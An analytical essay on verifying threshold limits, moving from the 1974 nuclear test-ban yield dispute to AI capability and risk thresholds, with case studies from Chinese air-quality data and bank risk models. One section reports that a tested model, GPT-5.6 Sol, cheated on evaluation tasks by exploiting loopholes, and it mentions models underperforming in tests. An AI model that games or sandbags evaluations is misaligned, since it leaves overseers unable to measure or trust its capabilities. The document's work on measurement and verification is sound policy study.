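Some limits are stated as exact physical quantities that outsiders cannot measure directly. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union set a red line for underground nuclear tests, agreeing not to test any weapon with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. But each government had to estimate the yield of the other's explosions from the tremors they sent through the Earth, which required several assumptions. Americans argued over one of those assumptions for most of the next fourteen years.

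### How the limit came to be 150 kilotons

The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the US and Soviet delegations drafted the treaty before President Richard Nixon came to Moscow, leaving the yield limit blank for him and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to fill in at the summit. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon first proposed 100. Overnight, his secretary of state learned that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150, and raised the offer before the Soviets had replied.

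American officials thought they could monitor any of the three proposed limits from outside the Soviet Union. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 kilotons was probably chosen because it interfered least with the American weapons programme. In Altman's terms, the line was arbitrary but precise.

Both governments began observing the limit in 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty. Over the next 14 years the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

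### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. P waves, the fastest, travel through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. Distant stations can detect them even from small explosions. Seismologists measure the height of the wave in its first few seconds, divide it by the length of one cycle, take the logarithm and adjust for distance. The average across many stations is the explosion's magnitude.

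They then convert the magnitude into a yield. The general formula appears in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress:

M = A + B log Y + bias correction

M is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and seismologists work out the constants A and B from explosions whose yields they already know. For the Americans these were mostly their own tests in Nevada, along with some French ones in the Sahara. The US government classified its constants, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a version for large explosions in Nevada. With the terms rearranged and M as the P-wave magnitude, it is:

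log Y = 1.25 M − 4.95

The formula needs a bias correction because P waves travel better through the rock under the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, than through the rock under Nevada. The deep rock under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid. A Soviet explosion therefore produced a larger magnitude than a Nevada explosion of the same yield, so analysts subtracted a correction from the Soviet magnitude before applying the Nevada formula.

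The largest Soviet explosions after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2. Without a correction, the formula gives 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.8, which means a yield of 10^2.8, or about 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit. The table repeats the calculation with different corrections.

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Yield of a magnitude 6.2 test | Where the correction comes from |
|---|---|---|
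| None | 630 kilotons | Treats Kazakhstan as if it were Nevada |
| 0.2 | 355 kilotons | US government's choice in 1977, according to Evernden and Marsh |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons | Evernden and Marsh's minimum for both Soviet test sites |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons | Evernden and Marsh's preferred value for Semipalatinsk |
| 0.5 | 150 kilotons | The value that would put the test exactly at the limit |

Each increase of 0.1 lowers the calculated yield by a quarter, so it halves between 0.2 and 0.45. The explosion and the seismic records are the same in every row.

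Other choices also affected the estimates. A group including the seismologist Lynn Sykes used the smaller correction of 0.35, but started from a different set of published magnitudes and adjusted them for the recording stations. It calculated that the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged 153 kilotons, while Evernden and Marsh, using a different correction, put the largest ones at about 175. Both groups thought the evidence was consistent with Soviet compliance.

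### Cheating or geology

Between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Several Soviet tests had produced much larger seismic magnitudes than American tests at 150 kilotons. The largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk had also risen from 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 within a few years, which made it look as if the Soviet Union had first obeyed the limit and then exceeded it.

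Critics of the Soviet Union also distrusted the correction because the US government raised it several times, and each increase reduced the calculated yield of past tests. To them, this looked like changing the arithmetic to excuse cheating. Officials also argued that a secret test at 300 to 450 kilotons would have been valuable to the Soviets, because most of their long-range missiles carried warheads of around 500 kilotons by then.

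Many seismologists replied that the apparent cheating came from using too small a correction. Their best evidence came from surface waves, which largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet explosions, the Nevada P-wave formula gave yields three to four times as high as the surface waves did. Evernden and Marsh also estimated the correction from the time P waves took to reach various stations, and got 0.45.

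The Nevada formula also overestimated an American test in Alaska, where the rock transmits waves well too. The United States exploded an 80-kiloton device there in 1965, and the formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons. By Evernden and Marsh's formula, this error implies a correction of about 0.46 for the Alaskan site.

The rise in magnitudes also has innocent explanations. For example, the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the Soviet government had offered to let Americans calibrate the Kazakh site with explosions of known yield. Calibration would also have improved the evidence about past tests, so a government that had been cheating would have had good reason not to offer it.

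The seismologists' evidence rules out large, regular violations much better than small ones. Even with their preferred correction, Evernden and Marsh calculated that the five largest tests at Semipalatinsk had yields of 155 to 195 kilotons. They expected some seismological detail to account for the excess over 150 kilotons but admitted that nobody had yet shown this. They also argued that the Soviet Union would gain no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150.

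### The verifier chose the assumption

The disputed correction came from a panel of scientists advising the US Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests. In 1977 the panel agreed unanimously that a correction was needed, but recommended one about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet explosions. This made a test near the limit more likely to look like a violation.

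The developers and banks in the earlier examples picked assumptions that made their own risks look smaller, whereas here the party doing the checking picked one that made the other party look guilty. The panel had a defensible reason, since an analyst who would rather raise a false alarm than miss a violation should use a low correction. But the government then used the resulting figures to make public accusations, which required the most likely value.

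Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to avoid a complete ban on nuclear tests and used doubts about verification to delay it. They quote a former Pentagon official who wrote that some colleagues welcomed the limitations of the government's favoured measuring method because arguing about it would use up time.

Both men had a stake in the argument. Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations near the test sites, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to help the Soviet Union, also concluded from statistical studies that Soviet testing was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

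### Measurement errors at the limit

Even with the right correction, each estimate had some random error. American officials described their method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. About half would be above 150. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the Soviet Union carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there was a 92 per cent chance that at least one would measure 225 or more. A country that repeatedly tested right up to the limit would almost certainly appear to have broken it at some point, even if it had not.

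Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it.

Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. The chance of a 300-kiloton test measuring 150 or less was under 1 in 40, and the chance of two such tests both measuring that low was about 1 in 1,600. A government planning to cheat could not count on random errors, which were just as likely to make its test look bigger. It could exploit a consistent error, but only if it knew that the error made its tests look smaller. The American correction was too small, so it made Soviet tests look larger than they were.

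The two governments had expected some breaches, because weapons designers cannot predict a yield exactly. In talks in 1974 and 1976, they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation. Such a breach would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

This understanding, known as the "whoops" clause, allowed the treaty to survive an accident. It also created a small loophole, because a government could plan a slight breach and call it an accident. The understanding did not define "slight".

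The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to policing a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Police don't ticket a driver at 58.7, the equivalent of 160 kilotons, because speedometers and radar are not that exact. By the same standard, one side would need to measure a yield of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that the other had probably broken the limit. The office advised drafters to set a threshold where going slightly over would bring little military benefit.

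### What the 1990 protocols changed

The simplest way to settle the argument was to measure explosions of known yield at the Soviet test sites. Under the original protocol, each government would supply geological data and the yields of two tests for each distinct area, but only after ratification. The Senate twice failed to complete ratification, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet explosions accurately. This blocked the data that would have improved the measurements. The exchange would not have satisfied everyone, because nobody could independently check the yields each government supplied. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988.

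President Ronald Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the device. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and technicians calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment found that seismic measurements could be as accurate at a calibrated site.

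CORRTEX estimates also depended on the analyst's choices. For one American test of 62 kilotons, data from a 4.5-millisecond window gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons, while a narrower window gave 60. Analysts knew which window to use only because they had experience with similar rock.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each invited the other's scientists to measure one of its tests. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty.

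In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped describing Soviet violations as "likely" and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the threshold. In June the two governments agreed on new protocols that kept the 150-kiloton limit but settled how to measure tests against it and allowed each side's instruments onto the other's territory. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the protocols provided for both seismic monitoring and on-site measurement of the shock wave for any test planned above 50 kilotons.

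The protocols took effect on 11 December 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so nobody ever used them to measure a Soviet explosion.

### A 40-hour line for AI

Capability thresholds for AI pose a similar problem, and there is less agreement on how to measure them. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, reports each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. Suppose a treaty required international inspection of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, or one working week.

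In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model made by OpenAI. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, an article on the news site Transformer, explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, by breaking the rules of a task or exploiting a loophole in it, more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. Its time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

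| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | Above a 40-hour line? |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | Yes, but the range is 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Yes |

METR said it considered none of these figures a robust measurement, as the trade magazine R&D World reported.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense because an attempt that exploits a loophole does not show that the model can do the task. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case this rule underestimates it. Discarding such attempts seems neutral, but it left METR with little data on several of the longest tasks, which matter most to the result.

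The estimate moves so much partly because METR has to extrapolate. It fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve falls to 50 per cent. For a very capable model, that length can exceed the longest task in the test. In an invented example, a model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 60 per cent of eight-hour tasks. A standard curve through those two points falls to 50 per cent at about 19 hours. If testers reclassify some cheating attempts as successes and the eight-hour rate rises to 70 per cent, the curve falls to 50 per cent at about 210 hours. A treaty limit of 40 hours would lie between the two results. American analysts extrapolated similarly when they applied a formula from Nevada to explosions in Kazakhstan.

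A treaty could write METR's usual rule into its text, as the 1990 protocols fixed the method of measurement. This would prevent arguments after the result was known, but a model that cheated more would score lower and might escape inspection. Counting cheating as success would make some models look far more capable than they are. Test designers could reduce the problem by writing tasks that are harder to cheat on. Weak elicitation, or a model that underperforms in tests, can also keep a result under the line.

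METR also depended on the company whose model it was testing, whereas American seismologists didn't need Soviet permission to record an explosion or publish its magnitude. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its unedited reasoning, and because this included sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR still published an unflattering result and all three figures.

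### What developers find about their own models

AI companies wrote most of the capability thresholds now in use, and each company decides whether its own models have crossed them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2).

In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. These statements are compatible, since a model could give skilled people a lot of help without helping them create a new kind of weapon. But no test result alone can show whether a model has crossed the threshold, because someone has to judge how much help is significant and how different a weapon must be to count as novel. Anthropic wrote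 the threshold and made that judgment about its own product. It may well have been right, but outsiders have no separate measurement to check its judgment against, whereas seismologists could compare surface waves with P waves.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed a forerunner of the CB-1 threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* says that Anthropic could not rule this out, though it had done so for earlier models.

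OpenAI has used the same standard for cyberattacks. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached "critical", the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls. It classified the model as critical on 1 September and began a limited release two days later, with restrictions on its cyber abilities.

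### Who has to prove what

A rule can require safeguards only when the evidence shows that a model has crossed the line, or it can require them unless the evidence shows that it has not. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard is the second kind. In the GPT-5.6 Sol test, discarding the cheating attempts gave a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. That range would not let an inspector prove that the model was above a 40-hour line, or let OpenAI prove that it was below, so the burden of proof would decide whether safeguards were required. With a range of 20 to 30 hours, or 50 to 60, it would make no difference who had the burden.

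The choice also affects how much developers benefit from poor testing. If an inspector has to prove that a model is dangerous, a vague result helps the developer, who has little reason to pay for a better test. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the developer has to prove that the model is not dangerous. A vague result then brings extra safeguards, so the developer gains less from uncertainty and has a reason to measure more carefully.

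But someone still has to decide what counts as ruling a capability out, and for now the companies decide this themselves, along with what follows if they can't. Astra's classification brought restrictions but did not prevent a release, so OpenAI could admit to the danger and keep the product. If the same admission triggered an international ban, the company would have a much stronger reason to conclude that it could rule the danger out. A strict reading of the rule creates the opposite problem. If no available test can exclude a capability, every advanced model will be over the line, and the threshold will no longer separate dangerous models from others.

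American officials applied a harsh version of this standard to the Soviet Union. In 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the United States aimed to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt but could not yet do so. He gave this as the reason for calling Soviet violations likely, treating a lack of proof of compliance as evidence of violation.

OpenAI's reasoning is sounder because the company used its uncertainty to justify precautions, not an accusation. An AI treaty could likewise let an inconclusive test trigger closer inspection but require stronger evidence to declare a breach. The "whoops" clause similarly called for consultations after a slight breach.

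A party that must prove its compliance also needs a way to do so. In July 1987, for example, while Washington was still alleging violations, the Soviet Union offered to let Americans calibrate the Kazakh site. A developer could similarly offer to let foreign inspectors choose the tasks, run the tests on its model themselves, and publish the results without its approval.

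## Which kind of gaming is easier to detect

Detecting gaming can mean four different things, and an inspector may manage one without the others:

- Noticing the conduct, for example learning that a developer trained a model just under a limit or left a route to disaster out of its risk estimate.
- Showing intent, which means ruling out a mistake or an ordinary commercial reason.
- Proving it to other states, including governments that would rather not believe it.
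- Doing so before the harm occurs.

Red lines could plausibly be easier to police, because inspectors can observe where a developer stands in relation to a line, and developers who game it tend to gather just below it. But the same could plausibly be true of numeric ceilings. A developer has to write down the assumptions behind its risk estimate, so others can compare them with rival estimates and, later, with events. Each argument depends on conditions that hold only in some fields.

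### Bunching in Chinese air-quality data

Economists look for gaming of a threshold by testing for bunching, an excess of cases just on the permitted side. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) applied such a test to Chinese cities. The central government required 113 cities to report their own readings of an air pollution index every day, and counted a day as a "blue-sky day" if the index was below 100. From 2006 to 2010, a city earned the full 20 points for air quality in an annual assessment if more than 85 per cent of its days were blue-sky days. Below that level, each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. Officials' chances of promotion depended partly on such assessments.

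Residents could hardly have told a day at 99 from a day at 101, but only the first counted as a blue-sky day. An official with a reading slightly over the cut-off could therefore gain a blue-sky day by making a small change that was almost impossible to notice.

Ghanem and Zhang obtained the confidential daily measurements behind the index for 2001 to 2010. For each city they estimated how common days were just below the cut-off (f₋) and just above it (f₊), and calculated:

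θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

If the frequency of days changes smoothly across the cut-off, θ is close to zero. If a city reports 100 days in a narrow band below the cut-off and 70 in an equal band above it, θ is ln 0.7, or about −0.36. Ghanem and Zhang flagged a city if its θ was so far below zero that only 5 per cent of honest cities would get such a result by chance.

Ghanem and Zhang flagged 61 cities, or 55 per cent, for their reports of PM10, the small airborne particles responsible for about three-quarters of the days that failed. They would have flagged about six by chance alone. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61, but Shanghai was not. When they repeated the test at two other concentrations, where officials had nothing to gain, they found no such drop. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, a separate study of 37 large cities, also found a break at the blue-sky cut-off.

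A city's readings can also bunch below the cut-off lawfully. Some cities closed factories for a time or required cleaner fuels to reach their targets, which did reduce pollution. Ghanem and Zhang argued that these measures lower the average but cannot bring a city's air to 99 rather than 101, because the weather also affects it. Lawful measures should therefore produce a gradual hump in the distribution of readings below the cut-off, while altered readings should produce a sudden drop at the cut-off.

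The test would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because the whole distribution would shift without a break. It also measures how confident an analyst can be that a break exists, not how much a city altered its data. And it does not show how officials produced the break. They might have falsified numbers, or they might have discarded the worst hours and blamed faulty equipment, since the rules required only 12 hours of valid particle readings a day.

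Ghanem and Zhang called their evidence suggestive and said that independent measurements would be the best check. The US government had such measurements for a few cities, from monitors at its embassies and consulates. *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs* (2021) reports that Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann found statistically significant differences between those readings and the ones from local governments. Because the monitors are in different places, the differences don't show which readings are wrong, but they give a foreign government its own evidence to cite.

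China's central government later installed automatic monitors, so local officials no longer reported the readings. Michael Greenstone and three colleagues compared readings from 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities before and after the change. Reported particle levels rose on average once the monitors were running, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. This comparison is stronger evidence of manipulation than a break in a graph, and the monitors also removed much of the opportunity to cheat.

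### Why bunching would show less about AI developers

Ghanem and Zhang could tell gaming from lawful adaptation because no city can control its air pollution exactly. A developer can control the size of its training run, and can stop at 9.9 × 10^24 operations. Developers who trained smaller models to avoid the EU's extra duties would leave a sharp gap in reported training compute just above 10^25 operations, and so would developers who moved work into stages that the rule did not count. The gap would therefore show that the threshold had influenced developers, but not whether they had gamed it.

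Scores on capability tests suit the method better because they depend partly on luck. Suppose a treaty imposes a duty on any model that succeeds on at least half of 200 test tasks. A model that would succeed on 54 per cent of such tasks in the long run will still score below half in about one test in nine. If its developer runs five tests with fresh tasks each time, there is about a 45 per cent chance that at least one score falls below half. If many developers reported only their lowest score, reported scores would bunch just under the threshold and leave a gap above it that chance could not explain. A treaty could prevent this by requiring developers to submit every result.

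The larger problem is the small number of cases. Ghanem and Zhang had about 3,650 days of readings for a city that reported every day for ten years, but only a few companies train the most advanced models. Suppose ten models come close to a threshold over several years, and five would cross it without gaming. If developers use gaming to keep three of those five below the threshold, inspectors will see eight below and two above. Chance alone would put at least eight of ten below about 5.5 per cent of the time, so even with this much gaming, the evidence would fall just short of the standard that Ghanem and Zhang applied to a single city.

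Inspectors could find more cases at a lower threshold. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval for training runs above 10^22 operations, and far more organisations work at that scale. But a bunching test there would mostly measure the behaviour of developers whose models worry inspectors least.

### Finding the projects nobody declares

Inspectors can observe a developer's position only if they know the project exists. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking declared computing and ruling out undeclared computing. Inspectors check declared computing by confirming that a developer produced its models as it claims and that the models have the properties the rule requires. They rule out undeclared computing by accounting for how every known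 data centre uses its time and establishing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large collection of scattered chips.

Hiding a data centre is a violation rather than gaming, but it still affects the comparison. The case for red lines relies on an observable quantity, and a count of declared operations is of little use if a government can run others elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use attached devices, one to intercept the data passing between chips and the other to record signals such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These three need the least preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how loyal the people involved are and how well they lie. Many of the technical devices do not exist yet, and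 Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors can follow the chips from the factory. Data centres are harder to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a group of centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could function as a single large centre.

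For known data centres, Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors verify enough entries to show that too little unverified chip time remains for a forbidden run. The unverified share has to be small. Suppose a centre has 10,000 H100 chips and inspectors can verify 95 per cent of their time. The remaining 5 per cent equals 500 chips working continuously. At half their top speed, those chips would take about six and a half weeks to perform 10^24 operations, the level at which the draft treaty bans training.

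Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart think that such access can often substitute for missing technology, but that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research first. They estimate that one device for monitoring chips could be ready to fit to existing hardware in under two years. They also warn that the science of testing models is immature, so inspectors might confirm they had tested the right model and still learn little about whether it was dangerous.

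Even complete verification may find only lawful conduct. Baker and colleagues note that proving a model stayed below a given number of operations does not show that the rule serves its purpose, which needs a separate analysis.

### Comparing estimates of the same risk

A developer that submits a risk model has to state a probability for each step in writing, and a reader can check those figures against someone else's. Comparison works best when several organisations have estimated the same thing, as banks routinely do because they often share large loans.

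Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used data from a programme in which American regulators collect each bank's estimates for these shared loans. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loan facilities between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they compared each bank's estimate of the borrower's probability of default with the median of the banks' estimates at the same time. One bank's estimates averaged 25 per cent below the median and another's averaged 69 per cent above it.

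The banks with less capital, which gained the most from a low estimate, tended to give lower estimates. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimate of a loan's probability of default was on average 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with an estimated probability of 0.7 per cent for the typical loan.

Plosser and Santos tested several innocent explanations. The pattern appeared within the same bank as its capital rose and fell, so it did not arise only because some banks are bolder than others. It also held after they allowed for how selective each bank was, and it was stronger among banks that had arranged the loan and so had less freedom to pick. This makes it less likely that banks short of capital were just choosing loans they judged unusually safe. The pattern was stronger for riskier and larger loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and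 for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, which suggests that those banks left information out of the figures they reported.

This evidence is about groups of banks. It shows that some gave lower estimates than others but not which estimates were right, and it would not reveal a bias shared by all 15. Disagreement is not itself a sign of gaming either. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large American banks and also found wide differences in estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. An inspector who accused every bank with an unusual estimate would mostly accuse honest ones.

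The choice of method can be as revealing as the final figure. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, uses hand-collected data on how banks estimated their trading risk, including how many past days of data they used. Some methods were associated with systematically different reported risk, and banks with little equity capital tended to choose the less conservative ones. A regulator can look for this pattern without knowing the true risk.

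An AI regulator would have no equivalent of the shared loans, because normally only the developer estimates the risk of an unreleased model, and only the developer has the information to do so properly. The closest substitute is a common test case. Plosser and Santos mention that the UK's Financial Services Authority compared banks' estimates for a hypothetical set of loans. An AI treaty body could similarly describe a hypothetical model, including its test scores, safeguards and customers, and ask every developer to estimate its risk. If a company estimated that the hypothetical model's safeguards would fail 40 per cent of the time, but that similar safeguards on its own model would fail only 20 per cent of the time, it would have to explain the difference.

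Companies would learn to expect the exercise. Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons may lead banks to report what they think other banks will report, instead of what they believe. With only a few developers, all with an interest in low figures, the estimates could agree closely and still be far too low.

### Checking estimates against events

Backtesting is another way to check an estimate. It compares a stated probability with how often the event then happens. Banks use it for their trading risk. Each day a bank states an amount that its losses should exceed on only one day in 100, and it must hold more capital when that amount is larger. A day when losses exceed the stated amount is called an exception. A bank with accurate estimates should have two or three exceptions over 250 trading days, which is about a year.

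The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out how supervisors should respond. Up to four exceptions fall in a green zone and need no action. Five to nine fall in a yellow zone, where the supervisor normally raises the bank's capital requirement unless the bank can show its model is sound. Ten or more fall in a red zone, where the increase is nearly automatic. The committee, a group of bank supervisors that writes international standards, calculated how often honest and dishonest banks would land in each zone.

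| True chance of an exception on a given day | Chance of five or more in 250 days | Chance of ten or more in 250 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent, as the bank claims | 10.8 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 56.1 per cent | 3.0 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 87.2 per cent | 22.1 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 99.5 per cent | 80.5 per cent |

A bank that claims 1 per cent when the true rate is 3 per cent will therefore leave the green zone about 87 per cent of the time within a year. If losses follow the usual bell curve, understating possible losses by only about a fifth is enough to produce that rate. About one honest bank in nine will also have five or more exceptions through bad luck, which is why the committee chose three zones instead of a single cut-off and put the burden of proof on the bank in the middle one. Under the current standards, published by the Bank for International Settlements,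 supervisors still respond to the number of exceptions over 250 trading days.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) used the same idea to look for gaming in the stated risks and exceptions of 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. A bank that takes more risk should state a larger possible loss, so its number of exceptions should not change. But banks had more exceptions after their capital fell. When a bank's capital was well below its own average, it had 1.17 exceptions in the next quarter on average, compared with 0.15 when its capital was well above average. An accurate model would produce about 0.63 per quarter.

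Banks short of capital might have had worse models, especially during the financial crisis. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. Begley and colleagues think a bank's model quality is unlikely to change so abruptly at that point. They also found that when a bank's capital was low, its stated risk responded less to recent market swings, so banks may have used their discretion over how much weight to give those swings to lower the figure.

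Even for banks, backtesting detects gaming late. A bank that understates its risk saves capital immediately and faces a penalty only if exceptions follow, by which time raising money may be cheaper. Plosser and Santos cite a theoretical result that the expected punishment for a false report must exceed the cost of an honest one. If a bank saves $1 million by reporting falsely and supervisors catch it one time in ten, the penalty must exceed $10 million.

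Supervisors also learn little from calm years about how many exceptions to expect in bad ones. The banks in Begley and colleagues' data averaged only 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, which made them look very cautious, but 1.52 a quarter from 2007 to 2009, during the financial crisis.

For AI catastrophes, the method fails almost completely, because ten years without a catastrophe are about 90 per cent likely even if the true risk is 1 in 100 a year instead of the claimed 1 in 10,000. An inspector who started out thinking the two figures equally likely would still see about a 47 per cent chance that the claim was false after those ten years. Inspectors would have to wait about 300 years for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one catastrophe. If they pooled ten developers that all made the same false claim, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of no catastrophe in ten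 years, and a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

A single disaster would be powerful evidence against the developer's claim, because it would be almost 100 times as likely in those ten years if the true risk were 1 in 100. But that evidence would come only after the ceiling had failed to prevent a disaster.

Inspectors can backtest some steps in a risk model much sooner. In the earlier five-step example, the developer cut its estimate of how often safeguards fail from 40 per cent to 20 per cent. Testers could make 50 independent attempts to get past the safeguards and challenge the estimate if at least 16 succeeded. They would catch the false figure about 90 per cent of the time and wrongly challenge a true figure of 20 per cent about 3 per cent of the time.

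Correcting that one step would raise the developer's total from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 16,000, still under the ceiling of 1 in 10,000. If inspectors also ran trials in which volunteers attempted harmless versions of the attacker's remaining work, and the results restored the estimate for that step to its original 0.25, the total would be 1 in 8,000, over the ceiling. The other three steps are how often someone attempts the harm, how often they rely on the AI system, and whether anyone intervenes in time. Testers cannot recruit or observe the people these steps depend on, so this check would be much less likely to catch a developer that understated only those steps.

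### What experts think

Many specialists worry about both kinds of gaming. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Oxford invited 379 experts in September and October 2024 to respond to 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 took part. The participants generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a risk threshold, and that there are no reliable methods for estimating the risks.

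Survey respondents were divided about compute thresholds. Some valued them because they are easy to measure and outsiders can verify them, while others objected that developers can game them and that they quickly become ineffective. Schuett and colleagues did not rank the two worries or ask which kind of gaming inspectors would find easier to detect. They also caution that not asking whether thresholds were appropriate at all may have implied that they were.

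### Four verdicts

Gaming a red line is easier to notice than gaming a risk estimate if the line concerns something inspectors can count. Inspectors may need only the developer's records and access to its data centre to learn that a model stopped just short of a compute limit. They can notice that a risk estimate omits a scenario only if someone has thought of that scenario. But some red lines, such as a ban on substantial help with weapons, also rest on an estimate, and gaming them would be just as hard to notice as gaming a risk estimate. A developer that conceals a model evades both kinds of limit, because it submits neither an operation count nor a risk estimate.

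A developer that stays just below a published limit often has no reason to hide its intent, and Nvidia was open about the A800. An analyst who deliberately understates a risk can usually call each figure a matter of judgment. The banking studies got around this by looking for patterns across many loans or quarters, but a regulator with a handful of AI developers could not do that. It would need evidence from inside the company, such as earlier drafts, discarded estimates, or a different figure the company used for its own decisions. In Behn and colleagues' study, for example, the interest rates German banks charged suggested that they knew their official estimates were too low.

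Intent is easier to show for a red line, but showing it proves less, because designing a product to fit a limit may be lawful. A company that knowingly reports a false risk estimate to get under a ceiling has gamed the ceiling by definition. A treaty could make such misreporting easier to prove by requiring developers to keep every version of an estimate, with the reasons for each change.

When a state tries to prove gaming to other states, the likely dispute depends on the type of limit. Under a compute limit, governments can agree on the operation count but disagree about whether the developer's conduct defeats the treaty's purpose, since they may have signed it for different reasons. Under a ceiling on estimated risk, they agree on the harm they want to prevent but disagree about its probability. The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests shows how long an argument over an estimate can last,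 even when both sides accept the limit and have their own instruments.

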